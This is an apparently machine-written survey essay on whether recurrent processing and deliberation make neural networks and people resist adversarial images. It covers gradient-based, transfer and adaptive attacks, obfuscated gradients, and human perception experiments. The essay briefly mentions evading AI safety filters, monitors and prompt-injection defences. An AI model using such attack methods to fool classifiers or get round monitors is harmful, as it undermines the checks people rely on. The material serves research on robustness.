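# Whether recurrent feedback and deliberation confer robustness to adversarial inputs

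## Adversarial inputs, feedforward passes and extra computation

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a machine-learning system err. In image recognition, it is usually an ordinary photograph with small changes to its pixels. A neural network that labelled the original correctly may give the altered copy a wrong label with near-total confidence, while a person sees the same object in both. Two research groups independently found ways to build such images for neural networks in 2013, and the problem remains unsolved. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) calls it unsolved even on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

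One possible explanation for why people resist adversarial inputs better than image networks do is that people spend more computation on each input. Most image networks send an input once through a fixed series of stages. The human visual system passes signals back and forth between its stages for as long as the person looks, and the person can also stop and think. If that extra computation protects people, more of it might protect machines. It might also help safety filters (classifiers that decide whether a request or an answer may pass) and monitors (models that read another AI system's outputs or actions and flag harmful ones), which people also try to evade.

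### From panda to gibbon

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from that year, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest possible step in an eight-bit image. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a survey for radiologists that reprints the image.

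An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to solve this problem:

minimise −log P(target class | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the perturbation (the list of changes to its pixel values) and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. −log P is zero when the network gives the target class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Minimising it therefore raises the probability of the target class. An attacker who does not need a particular wrong answer can instead lower the probability of the correct class. The panda image came from an untargeted attack of this kind.

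Attacks usually rely on the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how much the network's loss would change if that value rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient once and moved every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. Later attacks take many small steps, clipping the total change to within ε after each one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that this gives better results.

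Changes this small matter because they add up across many inputs. If a unit sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007 the sum shifts by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift it by about 0.03. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

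Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues stress in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be invisible. They count an answer as wrong when it differs from the label that people gave the clean image, and they assume that the perturbation is too small to change what the picture really shows. They reject defining a mistake as a departure from human judgement, because then no adversarial example for people could exist.

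### Budgets and attackers

Researchers mostly measure the budget in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the change to the image as a whole, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the common settings as ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two CIFAR-10 limits are not equivalent, since changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 limit. Units also vary. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues,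 2023) gives ε in steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so its 16 is the same as 16/255 in papers that scale pixel values from 0 to 1.

Real attackers do not keep to small perturbation budgets. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend such budgets, arguing that a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail when attackers are less restricted.

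The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attack uses the target's parameters and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on one system and tries it on another whose internals they can't see. This works surprisingly often, and Elsayed and colleagues cite evidence that an image which fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. Transfer is also the natural way to attack a human brain, because nobody can read its parameters.

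An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defence it targets. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case, but an attack can be either one without the other. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to weights or gradients. An attacker who has every parameter can still run an old attack on its default settings, which Carlini and colleagues warn may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) accepts tests against an attacker unaware of the defence only as a sanity check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same complaint about defences for language models.

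The best-established defence is adversarial training, which produces a robustified network by training a model on attacked inputs until it classifies them correctly. Among the 186 such models that Bunzel compares, the most robust on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Of the four robust networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the strongest falls from 79.7% accuracy on clean ImageNet images to 62.3% under attack. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended mistake, is thus still well above zero.

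The training also doesn't make networks categorise as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, which is chance level, whereas the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The test was harsh because the images targeted the networks being tested. On images made for other pairs, the networks did better than chance but still fell short of the agreement among people.

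### Single passes, loops and deliberation

In a feedforward pass, information travels through each stage once, from input to output. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes two kinds of connection that make a network recurrent. Lateral connections return a stage's output to the same stage for its next step. Top-down feedback connections carry it to an earlier stage, where it alters the processing.

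Primate vision uses both feedforward and recurrent processing. *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (2018) gives a delay of roughly 10 milliseconds between one cortical area and the next. Signals from the eye take 70 to 100 milliseconds to reach the inferior temporal cortex, at the top of the pathway for recognising objects, and signs of recurrent activity unfold over 100 to 200 milliseconds. Experimenters can try to cut this later activity short by showing an interfering pattern straight after the image, a method called backward masking. Some hold that people resemble feedforward networks when they see an image only briefly.

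Deliberation is computation on intermediate steps before an answer. A Go program deliberates when it plays out possible continuations before choosing a move, and a language model does so when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Extra loops, search and reasoning text are all forms of inference-time compute, which is computation done on an input after training. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) distinguishes written reasoning, which lengthens the text a model works on, from recurrence, which adds depth by applying the same block of layers again.

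### Unrolling the loop

A simple recurrent network follows the rule

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x)

where x is the image, h(t) is the network's internal activity after t steps, and f is the same function, with the same weights, every time. Three steps written out in full give

h(3) = f(f(f(h(0), x), x), x)

This is a three-layer feedforward network whose layers all share one set of weights and all receive the image. The same substitution works for any finite number of steps T. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a language model with this structure. It has eight physical layers, four of them in a loop, so running the loop 32 times gives an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

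*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes from the equivalence between recurrent networks and their unrolled feedforward versions that no task needs recurrence as such. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept the equivalence but reply that the unrolled network may be too large for a brain or a computer, and that a recurrent network can run longer on a hard image without new parameters. Both points seem right. But the two networks compute the same function, so exactly the same images fool them. Any robustness from recurrence must therefore come from what the repeated steps do to the image.

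Unrolling also serves the attacker. The unrolled network is a chain of ordinary differentiable steps, so the chain rule gives the effect of the image on the final state:

dh(T)/dx = Σ J(T−1) ⋯ J(t+1) · ∂f/∂x(t), summed over t = 0, …, T−1

J(s) is the derivative of f with respect to the internal state at step s, and the last term of the sum has no J factors. Each term traces the image's influence from one of the steps at which it entered through to the end. Developers train recurrent networks with backpropagation through time, which is nearly the same calculation but takes derivatives with respect to the weights. Long products can make the gradient too small or too large to be much use for steering an attack. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million. The gradient vanishes less in a network that receives the image at every step,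 because the terms for the latest steps contain few factors.

Search and written reasoning hinder attackers in a different way. They involve choosing among discrete moves or words, and such a choice has no useful derivative. The attacker must approximate the derivative or try many inputs and keep whatever works.

### How extra steps could help

Further computation might pull a distorted representation back towards something the network has learned. Geiping and colleagues designed their loop to settle into a steady state that does not depend on where it starts. This property is weaker than robustness, because the attacked image enters at every step. The settled state h* satisfies h* = f(h*, x + δ), so it can change whenever the perturbation δ changes.

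Extra computation might also let a network gather more evidence. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image network that runs until its confidence passes a threshold, so it finishes quickly on easy images and takes longer on hard ones. That stopping rule would fail on the adversarial panda image, because a network that is 99.3% confident in "gibbon" would stop at once. People may have an advantage because they move their eyes, and each glance samples the picture differently.

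A system that deliberates can check its answer against a rule, such as an instruction to ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker's words appear. McDonald and colleagues call such a rule a security specification, and argue that checking works only if the model can still represent the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it.

The remaining possibility is that extra steps only make the attack harder to compute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that repeated computation, once unrolled, is an extremely deep network whose gradients may vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on unusable gradients of some kind. If a defender rounds a network's class scores to a few decimal places, for example, the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack stalls,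 but nearly every image that fooled the original network still fools the new one. This may slow an attacker, which has some practical value, but it doesn't make the network robust because the harmful inputs are all still there. Pulling back, gathering evidence and checking can each reduce the number of those inputs.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose a system makes five passes over an input and takes a majority vote, and each pass errs with probability 0.2. If the errors are independent, the vote goes wrong only when at least three passes do:

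10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

With 21 passes the error drops to about 0.001. But if all the passes have the same weakness, they fail on the same inputs, and the error stays at 0.2 however many passes there are.

Most real systems probably lie in between. Suppose each pass has an overall error rate of 0.2, one input in ten defeats every pass, and errors on the other inputs are independent across passes. Taking a vote over five passes then lowers the error rate to about 0.11, and adding more votes can't lower it below 0.10.

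Random noise may cause an error on one pass and not the next, but an attacker searches for a δ that causes errors on every pass. Goodfellow and colleagues report that networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, and that averaging several models gives no significant protection. Five passes through a single network have even more in common than five networks do.

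### What an experiment has to report

Whether an experiment supports the case for extra computation depends on its answers to four questions.

- What was the extra computation? More loops, more search and more reasoning text could help by different routes, or fail by different routes.
- Who was the attacker, with what budget and what access?
- Could the attacker adapt to the extra computation? Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that the benefit depends heavily on the setting, including whether the attacker has access to the intermediate reasoning.
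- Did errors fall towards zero as computation grew, or level off? Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, saw attack success tend to zero in many of their tests on reasoning models, with important exceptions. A curve that flattens out well above zero is what shared errors would produce, and more of the same computation will not lower it.

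## Adversarial images shown to people for 63 milliseconds

Much of the interest in recurrence as a defence goes back to an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues got people to misidentify adversarial photographs by showing them very briefly. They reasoned that if the human brain resisted such attacks, that would prove a mechanism for resistance exists, and engineers could look for it. If the brain was fooled too, they thought researchers might do better to design systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are not robust.

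### Attacking ten networks to reach a brain

The team used a transfer attack, building each perturbation against ten image networks at once in the hope that one that fooled all ten would also fool a person. The networks were all feedforward, trained on ImageNet, and drawn from six designs in the Inception and ResNet families. Many ImageNet classes are things like dog breeds, which most people can't name, so the team added up the probabilities of related classes to get six familiar ones. They paired these as cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage.

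The attack raised the probability of the wrong class in each pair, as averaged over the networks:

P(y | X) ∝ exp( (1/10) Σ log Pₖ(y | X) )

Here Pₖ(y | X) is the probability that network k gives to class y for image X. The formula takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, which drops towards zero if even one network gives the class a very low probability, so the attack had to work on all ten. Each step changed every pixel value by 2 intensity levels out of 255. For the main condition, in which one of the two answers was right, the team kept only images that fooled all ten networks.

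Each network also had a blurring layer in front of it. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so a person would miss a perturbation that depends on fine detail at the edge of a picture. The layer used the viewing distance (61 cm) and the width of the picture (about 15 cm) to calculate how far each point lay from the centre of gaze, and it blurred the outer points more, following measurements from macaque monkeys. The attack could take gradients through this layer, so it used only detail that an eye could pick up.

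Elsayed and colleagues suspected that both the blur and the number of networks mattered. Their evidence was a single cat picture, which looked less like a dog when they removed the blur or attacked fewer networks. In later experiments with longer viewing times, Veerabadran and colleagues did not detect a reliable benefit from the blur.

### A glance, a mask and two buttons

The 38 participants worked at the researchers' institute but not on related projects. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen. A picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a backward mask of ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. Participants had more than two seconds after the mask to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". This gave them plenty of time to think about the picture, even though they had seen it only briefly.

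The short exposure was meant to reduce recurrent processing. It also led people to make some mistakes even on clean photographs, so that a small effect of the perturbation would show up in their accuracy.

The pictures came in four conditions:

- Clean: the original photograph, with its range of pixel values slightly compressed to leave room for a perturbation.
- Attacked: the photograph plus a perturbation of 32 levels towards the other class in the pair.
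- Flipped: the photograph plus the same perturbation turned upside down.
- False: a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of 40 levels towards one of the two available answers. Both answers are wrong.

A budget of 32 levels is eight times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, and people could see the perturbation on the screen. The flipped condition tests whether any noise of that strength would have the same effect. An upside-down perturbation has the same size and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the picture and has little effect on networks.

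That leaves open the possibility, raised by Veerabadran and colleagues, that a perturbation that lines up with a cat hides the parts that distinguish it from a dog, while the flipped version leaves them visible. An untimed test with cats and dogs gave this some support, since people still made slightly more errors on the attacked images.

The false condition better addresses the possibility that the perturbation only hides parts of the image, because hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to answer "dog" rather than "cat". It also helps answer a reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the study, who suggested that cats and dogs may simply look alike at a glance. Such confusion would not push answers towards whichever animal the attacker had picked.

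But the false condition also has a weakness. The team kept a false image only if it fooled at least seven of the ten networks. This could have favoured photographs that already looked a little like the target, and the experiment had no unaltered versions of them for comparison. Few attacks with such a large budget are likely to have failed, so the selection probably made little difference.

### What people answered

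The team first tried the images on two networks outside the original ten, one of them adversarially trained. Between 57% and 89% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the classes. The flipped perturbations succeeded at most 1.5% of the time.

The adversarial images also affected people, who chose the attacker's target more than half the time for all three pairs in the false condition. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for vegetables. People answered fastest where the bias was strongest, which Elsayed and colleagues take as a sign of confidence.

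When the right answer was available, most people did worse on the attacked images than on either the clean or the flipped ones. The p-values in the table compare average accuracy on attacked and flipped images.

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate on attacked than on clean | Less accurate on attacked than on flipped | p-value, attacked against flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 | below 0.001 |
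| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.05 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | below 0.001 |

The evidence here was weakest for the spiders and snakes pair, which had shown the strongest bias in the false condition. This may be because fewer people were tested on that pair.

Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) report this study again as Experiment 1 and give an overall effect size. They use the same data from the same 38 people, so this is not a replication. The error rate was higher on attacked than on flipped images, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points (t(91) = 4.463, Cohen's d = 0.66). This d means the gap was about two thirds of the standard deviation of the error rates. The 91 seems to come from counting one score per person per pair (35 + 24 + 32). Many people contributed two or three scores, so the scores are not independent and the interval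 is only a rough guide.

The study's most striking picture is a spider that people often mistook for a snake. After a brief look, one of the four people shown the clean version called it a snake, as did four of the six shown the attacked version. The picture illustrates the effect well, but one hand-picked image seen by ten people is weak evidence.

### Two readings of the result

Elsayed and colleagues report that the images fooled people at a glance but not people with unlimited time. They infer that lateral and top-down connections are involved in human robustness and offer two explanations.

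One possibility is that people with time to look are more robust because of recurrence, which would give engineers good reason to build it into their networks. The other is that unhurried people remain highly vulnerable, but attacks built on feedforward networks don't fool them because a brain with time to use its feedback works too differently from those networks. Someone with a good model of recurrent vision could then fool people however long they looked. One example in the paper is a politician's photograph altered so that viewers find the face untrustworthy.

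The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every attack in it came from feedforward networks. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of what a white-box attacker could do, whether the target is a network or a brain. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to build attacks using recurrent models of vision or models fitted to brain recordings.

One comparison in the data makes the simplest recurrence explanation less plausible. On cats and dogs, the accuracy of a ResNet that was not among the original ten models fell from 93% with flipped perturbations to 8.7% with adversarial ones, a loss of about 84 points. People who saw the images briefly lost between 4 and 9 points across the three pairs. If brief, masked viewing allowed little more than a feedforward pass, and feedforward processing were what made a system vulnerable to these images, people should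 have lost far more accuracy.

The mask may have left much of the recurrence in place, or most of the resistance may come from something else. Veerabadran and colleagues list recurrence as one of four possible explanations for the gap between people and networks. The others are that people learn from much richer visual experience, that they use vision for many purposes besides naming things, and that they represent objects and scenes in three dimensions. Even during brief viewing, most of the resistance could come from something other than recurrence if the networks are poor models of any human visual system.

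### The evidence from unhurried viewing

Both explanations depend on the assumption that people with time to look are not fooled. There is little direct evidence for this. The team sent out an email survey after the experiment, but the comparison they published from it covers only the spider picture, with 13 people who could look at length and the six who had seen it briefly. Otherwise, they invite readers to judge the printed examples for themselves.

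The design also made it very unlikely that the experiment would show unhurried people being fooled. Elsayed and colleagues kept the perturbations small enough that an unhurried person would still see the original class, and they judged every answer by the clean image's label. If an image had misled unhurried people, the natural conclusion would have been that the perturbation was too large and had changed what the picture showed. The researchers recognise this problem and say that any attempt to fool people without a time limit will need a better standard of truth than human labels. Their appendix includes an image of a cat, not used in the experiment, that looks rather like a dog no matter how long one looks at it.

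A further problem is that a short exposure takes away information as well as processing time. Suppose a viewer gathers evidence of strength s for the true class, the perturbation cancels an amount b of it, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 does the rest. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = Φ(s − b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a brief look with s = 1 and b = 0.25. The perturbation lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 77.3%, a loss of about 7 points, which is close to what the experiment found. Now let the person look longer, so that s = 3. The same perturbation lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 99.7%. Even if its strength triples along with the evidence, to b = 0.75, the loss is only about 1 point.

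This calculation includes no feedback. The effect shrinks because the true class becomes so obvious that a small perturbation no longer changes the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly say they kept the exposure brief to weaken the original image's influence, so that the perturbation's influence could show. Longer viewing also lets people move their eyes to see other parts of the picture sharply, which 63 milliseconds does not allow.

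Another reviewer for NIPS suggested varying the time limit, and later experiments have done so. These experiments show how quickly the effect fades, but a longer exposure gives people both more visual evidence and more recurrent processing, so the results don't separate the two.

### How much recurrence a mask removes

Backward masking depends on when feedback reaches the early visual areas. The picture's signal travels up through the visual system, and higher areas then send feedback down to check or refine it. If a mask has replaced the picture by then, the feedback arrives while the early areas are responding to the mask instead.

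There is good evidence that masks mainly disrupt later brain activity. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* (Tapia and Beck, 2014) reviews recordings in which a mask left the early response of the primary visual cortex largely intact but suppressed activity after about 100 milliseconds. In one study of human brain waves, activity in the first 110 milliseconds was the same whether or not people saw the masked figure. Two later waves, which the researchers attributed to feedback, disappeared when people did not see it.

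But much of this evidence comes from metacontrast masking, in which the mask surrounds the target without covering it. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* distinguishes this from pattern masking, in which the mask lies on top of the target. The random patterns in the 63-millisecond experiment were masks of this second kind. A mask that covers the picture can blend with it from the retina onwards, so the viewer loses information before any feedback is involved. Random patterns may also be rather weak masks for photographs. Tapia and Beck note that faces are best masked by faces and scenes by scenes, and they conclude that brief masked viewing does not strictly rule out recurrent processing.

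The exposure was also long for this method. *Vision* (2025) estimates that feedback reaches the primary visual cortex roughly 30 to 40 milliseconds after the picture's initial signal. A mask has to follow the picture within that time to block the feedback, so a mask shown after 63 milliseconds comes too late.

In *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, Zhaoping (2026) tested the timing with an illusion. When one dot of a pair is black and the other white, early visual cells respond as if the pair were tilted at right angles to its true direction. People normally see this false tilt only out of the corner of the eye. Zhaoping asked 15 people to judge the tilt of such pairs while looking straight at them. A mask followed each pair after 10 to 100 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds people did significantly worse than chance, so they were seeing the false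 tilt. At 20 milliseconds they were close to chance, and at 100 milliseconds they were nearly always right.

A model fitted to these answers splits the evidence into a feedforward part and a feedback part. For exposures of t milliseconds, once t is well above 17, it gives

feedforward = −0.484 × (1 − e^(−t/16.6))

feedback = 5.97 × (1 − e^(−(t/90.2)²))

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(feedforward + feedback)))

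The feedforward part is negative because it favours the wrong tilt. At 63 milliseconds it is −0.47 and the feedback part is 2.30, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 86%. Feedback is already nearly five times as large as the misleading first impression. Dot pairs are much simpler than photographs, so the ratio won't apply to photographs, but the result makes it hard to treat a 63-millisecond glance as a feedforward pass. The illusion is also a case of later processing overturning a wrong first answer, as the recurrence hypothesis requires, although nobody had optimised the dots to survive that processing.

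Recordings from people looking at photographs support the same conclusion. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They showed 17 people runs of 11 pictures, at 17 or 34 milliseconds each, and asked whether each run had included a face. The target was the middle picture, masked by the pictures before and after it. A separate group of 16 had seen the same target pictures alone for half a second each. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from the MEG signal which picture a person had seen, and measured how strongly the signal separated faces from objects. The table gives the times in milliseconds after the picture appeared.

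| Time per picture | Pictures first distinguishable | Pictures most distinguishable | Faces and objects most distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 28 | 121 | 136 |
| 34 ms | 64 | 100 | 169 |
| 17 ms | 70 | 96 | 197 |

When pictures were shown faster, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, as expected if the next picture cut it short, but information about category peaked later. A purely feedforward system should have produced category information at about the same time in every condition, so Mohsenzadeh and colleagues conclude that the brain compensated for a poor first signal with extra recurrent processing. By combining MEG with brain scans, they also found that at 34 milliseconds per picture, the early visual cortex became active a second time, at 169 milliseconds, just as category information was emerging in higher visual areas. At 17 milliseconds per picture, signs of the same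 return were not statistically significant.

These pictures were shown for about a quarter to a half as long as the adversarial ones and were masked with other photographs, yet recurrent processing still seems to have occurred. On this evidence, shorter exposures may even make the brain rely more on recurrence.

The journal's reviewers thought that even the first wave of activity was not purely feedforward. One of them noted that, in the first column of times, the earliest readable signal started later for pictures shown more briefly. A signal from a feedforward sweep alone should start at the same time however long the picture stays up. The reviewer took this to mean that feedback already contributes when the signal first becomes readable, and Mohsenzadeh and colleagues added the point to their paper.

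The reviewers also asked them to separate two effects of a fast sequence: it leaves less time to gather evidence, and the next picture interrupts feedback about the last one. The 63-millisecond experiment also has both effects. It used essentially one exposure time and always showed a mask after the image, so its data can't be used to tell how much of the extra error came from each.

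## Adversarial images shown to people with time to look

How much it helps people to look at an adversarial image for longer depends on the kind of network the attacker used to build the perturbation. If it was an ordinary image network, unlimited time removes most of the effect. People usually name the object correctly, although a slight bias towards the attacker's class remains. If it was a robustified network, most people report the wrong object, and looking for longer doesn't seem to help them.

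### A small bias that remains without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog part of the 63-millisecond experiment with no time limit, with 50 people recruited online. They misclassified 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the images with flipped perturbations. This 4.6-point gap lies within the 4-to-9-point interval for brief viewing. That interval comes from different people and includes two more pairs of classes, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little evidence that extra time removed the effect.

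People may have answered "dog" without seeing a dog, since the perturbation may only have hidden parts of the cat. With only two buttons to choose from, someone who can't make out a cat will sometimes press "dog", and the result looks the same as if the attack had worked as intended.

Their next experiments used smaller perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, and a different task. A person saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, under a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both images stayed on the screen until the person answered. The team generated the perturbations using six ImageNet networks. At each step of the attack, they randomly rotated, resized and shifted the picture so that the perturbations would still work on different screens and at different viewing angles.

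Showing pairs gets round a problem with longer viewing. In the simple model of the brief experiment, the evidence s for the true class grows with time until it swamps the perturbation. Here both pictures carry the same s, so it cancels out of the comparison:

P(choosing the targeted picture) = Φ(b / √2)

In this formula, b is the difference in pull between the two perturbations, and the noise in the impression each picture makes has a standard deviation of 1. The task can therefore detect a small b however long people look, but it can't show that anyone mistook the object for something else.

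Three of the experiments compared different pairs, and each has a weakness that another lacks. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals for how far people's choices exceeded the 50% expected by chance.

| Experiment | Example of a pair | People | Excess over 50%, in points | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 | The perturbations might only sharpen or blur the cat |
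| 3 | A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 | The first version is more visibly distorted |
| 4 | An omelette altered towards "cat", and the same omelette altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 | The question makes little sense |

Experiment 4 is the most convincing because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they can't simply have been choosing the more distorted one. Hidden parts don't explain the result either, since hiding parts of an omelette gives people no reason to find it more like a cat than a truck.

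The bias grew with the budget but was present even at 2 levels, where people in Experiment 4 chose the targeted picture on 52% of trials. A network that the team had not used to build the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Inattention can't account for much of this gap. If people had answered at random on a fifth of the trials, their rate on the rest would still have been only 52.5%. In the formula above, 52% corresponds to a b of about 0.07 and 85.3% to about 1.48, so the perturbation pulled the network roughly twenty times as hard. (A network gives the same answer every time, so in its case the noise stands for differences between pictures.)

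People were mostly unaware of the effect. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, and that people still see the original object clearly. In a separate test with single pictures, people made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16 levels. This evidence suggests that a brain with enough time and all its feedback available discounts most, but not all, of the perturbation.

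How strongly a perturbation affects people depends partly on the network attacked. In Experiment 5, 396 people compared two versions of a photograph, both altered towards the same class with a budget of 16. One perturbation came from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, and the other from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People reliably judged the self-attention version to be more like the target class (Cohen's d = 0.91). Its changes tended to follow the edges in the photograph, and people slightly favoured whichever perturbation had the stronger edges. Self-attention is less like the anatomy of the visual system than convolution is, so a network's resemblance to the brain's wiring evidently doesn't explain why its attacks carry over to people.

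### Can people guess what the network saw?

A related dispute is whether people who have time to think can work out why a network gave a strange answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight untimed experiments with 1,800 people. Most participants guessed which label a machine had given each picture. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had classified as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When other participants chose from all 48 labels, 88% still did better than chance.

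Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that the last figure counts people, not pictures. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing blindly will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. For blindfolded participants this gives

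P(2 or more) + ½ P(exactly 1) ≈ 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45

so 45% of them would count as agreeing. The average person in fact matched the machine on 10.1% of the pictures, where chance is 2.1%. Not one of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of them.

Agreement with the network also depended on the alternative labels people were given. One pattern contains a glowing orange curve, which a network classifies as a volcano. Random alternatives make "volcano" an easy guess, so Dujmović and colleagues instead offered competing labels for objects that could also have such a curve, namely "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten patterns, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives but 28.5% with competing ones, where chance is 25%. When the team generated new patterns resembling television static, agreement was at chance. For patterns that fooled at least nine out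 of ten networks, agreement was well above chance with random alternatives but slightly below chance with competing ones.

The two groups' results are compatible. People can pick up some of the features a network responds to, such as a colour or a curve, and use them to rule out poor labels, but they seldom recognise the object named by the network's label. Zhou and Firestone largely accept this, distinguishing between looking like something and looking to be it, as a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. Their stronger claim, that human and machine classification are robustly related, is less well supported, because it rests on patterns and alternatives that happened to make guessing easy.

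Most of these pictures were patterns or had conspicuous markings, so they provide little evidence about subtle changes to photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda image. The later experiments with pairs found an influence at 2 levels, but it was so weak that detecting it took hundreds of people.

### Perturbations from robustified networks

The studies so far used attacks on ordinary networks. A robustified network has learned to ignore many faint patterns, so to change its answer, an attacker has to alter features it still relies on. These changes are often meaningful to people too, and such perturbations had already shifted the responses of neurons in monkeys. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether they would also change what people report.

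The researchers attacked four versions of ResNet-50, a standard feedforward network. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They showed the altered photographs to 119 people online for 200 milliseconds each, with no visual mask. Nine buttons then appeared, labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, and people could take as long as they wanted to answer.

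The largest budget in the main results was an ℓ2 norm of 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Each picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the root-mean-square change per value is

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 of 255 levels

This is nearly five times what the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows, measured in the same way. The attacker also needn't spread the change evenly, and could use the same budget to alter only a tenth of the values by 62 levels each. But two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by an ℓ2 distance of about 130, so the altered picture is still much closer to the original than to almost any other photograph.

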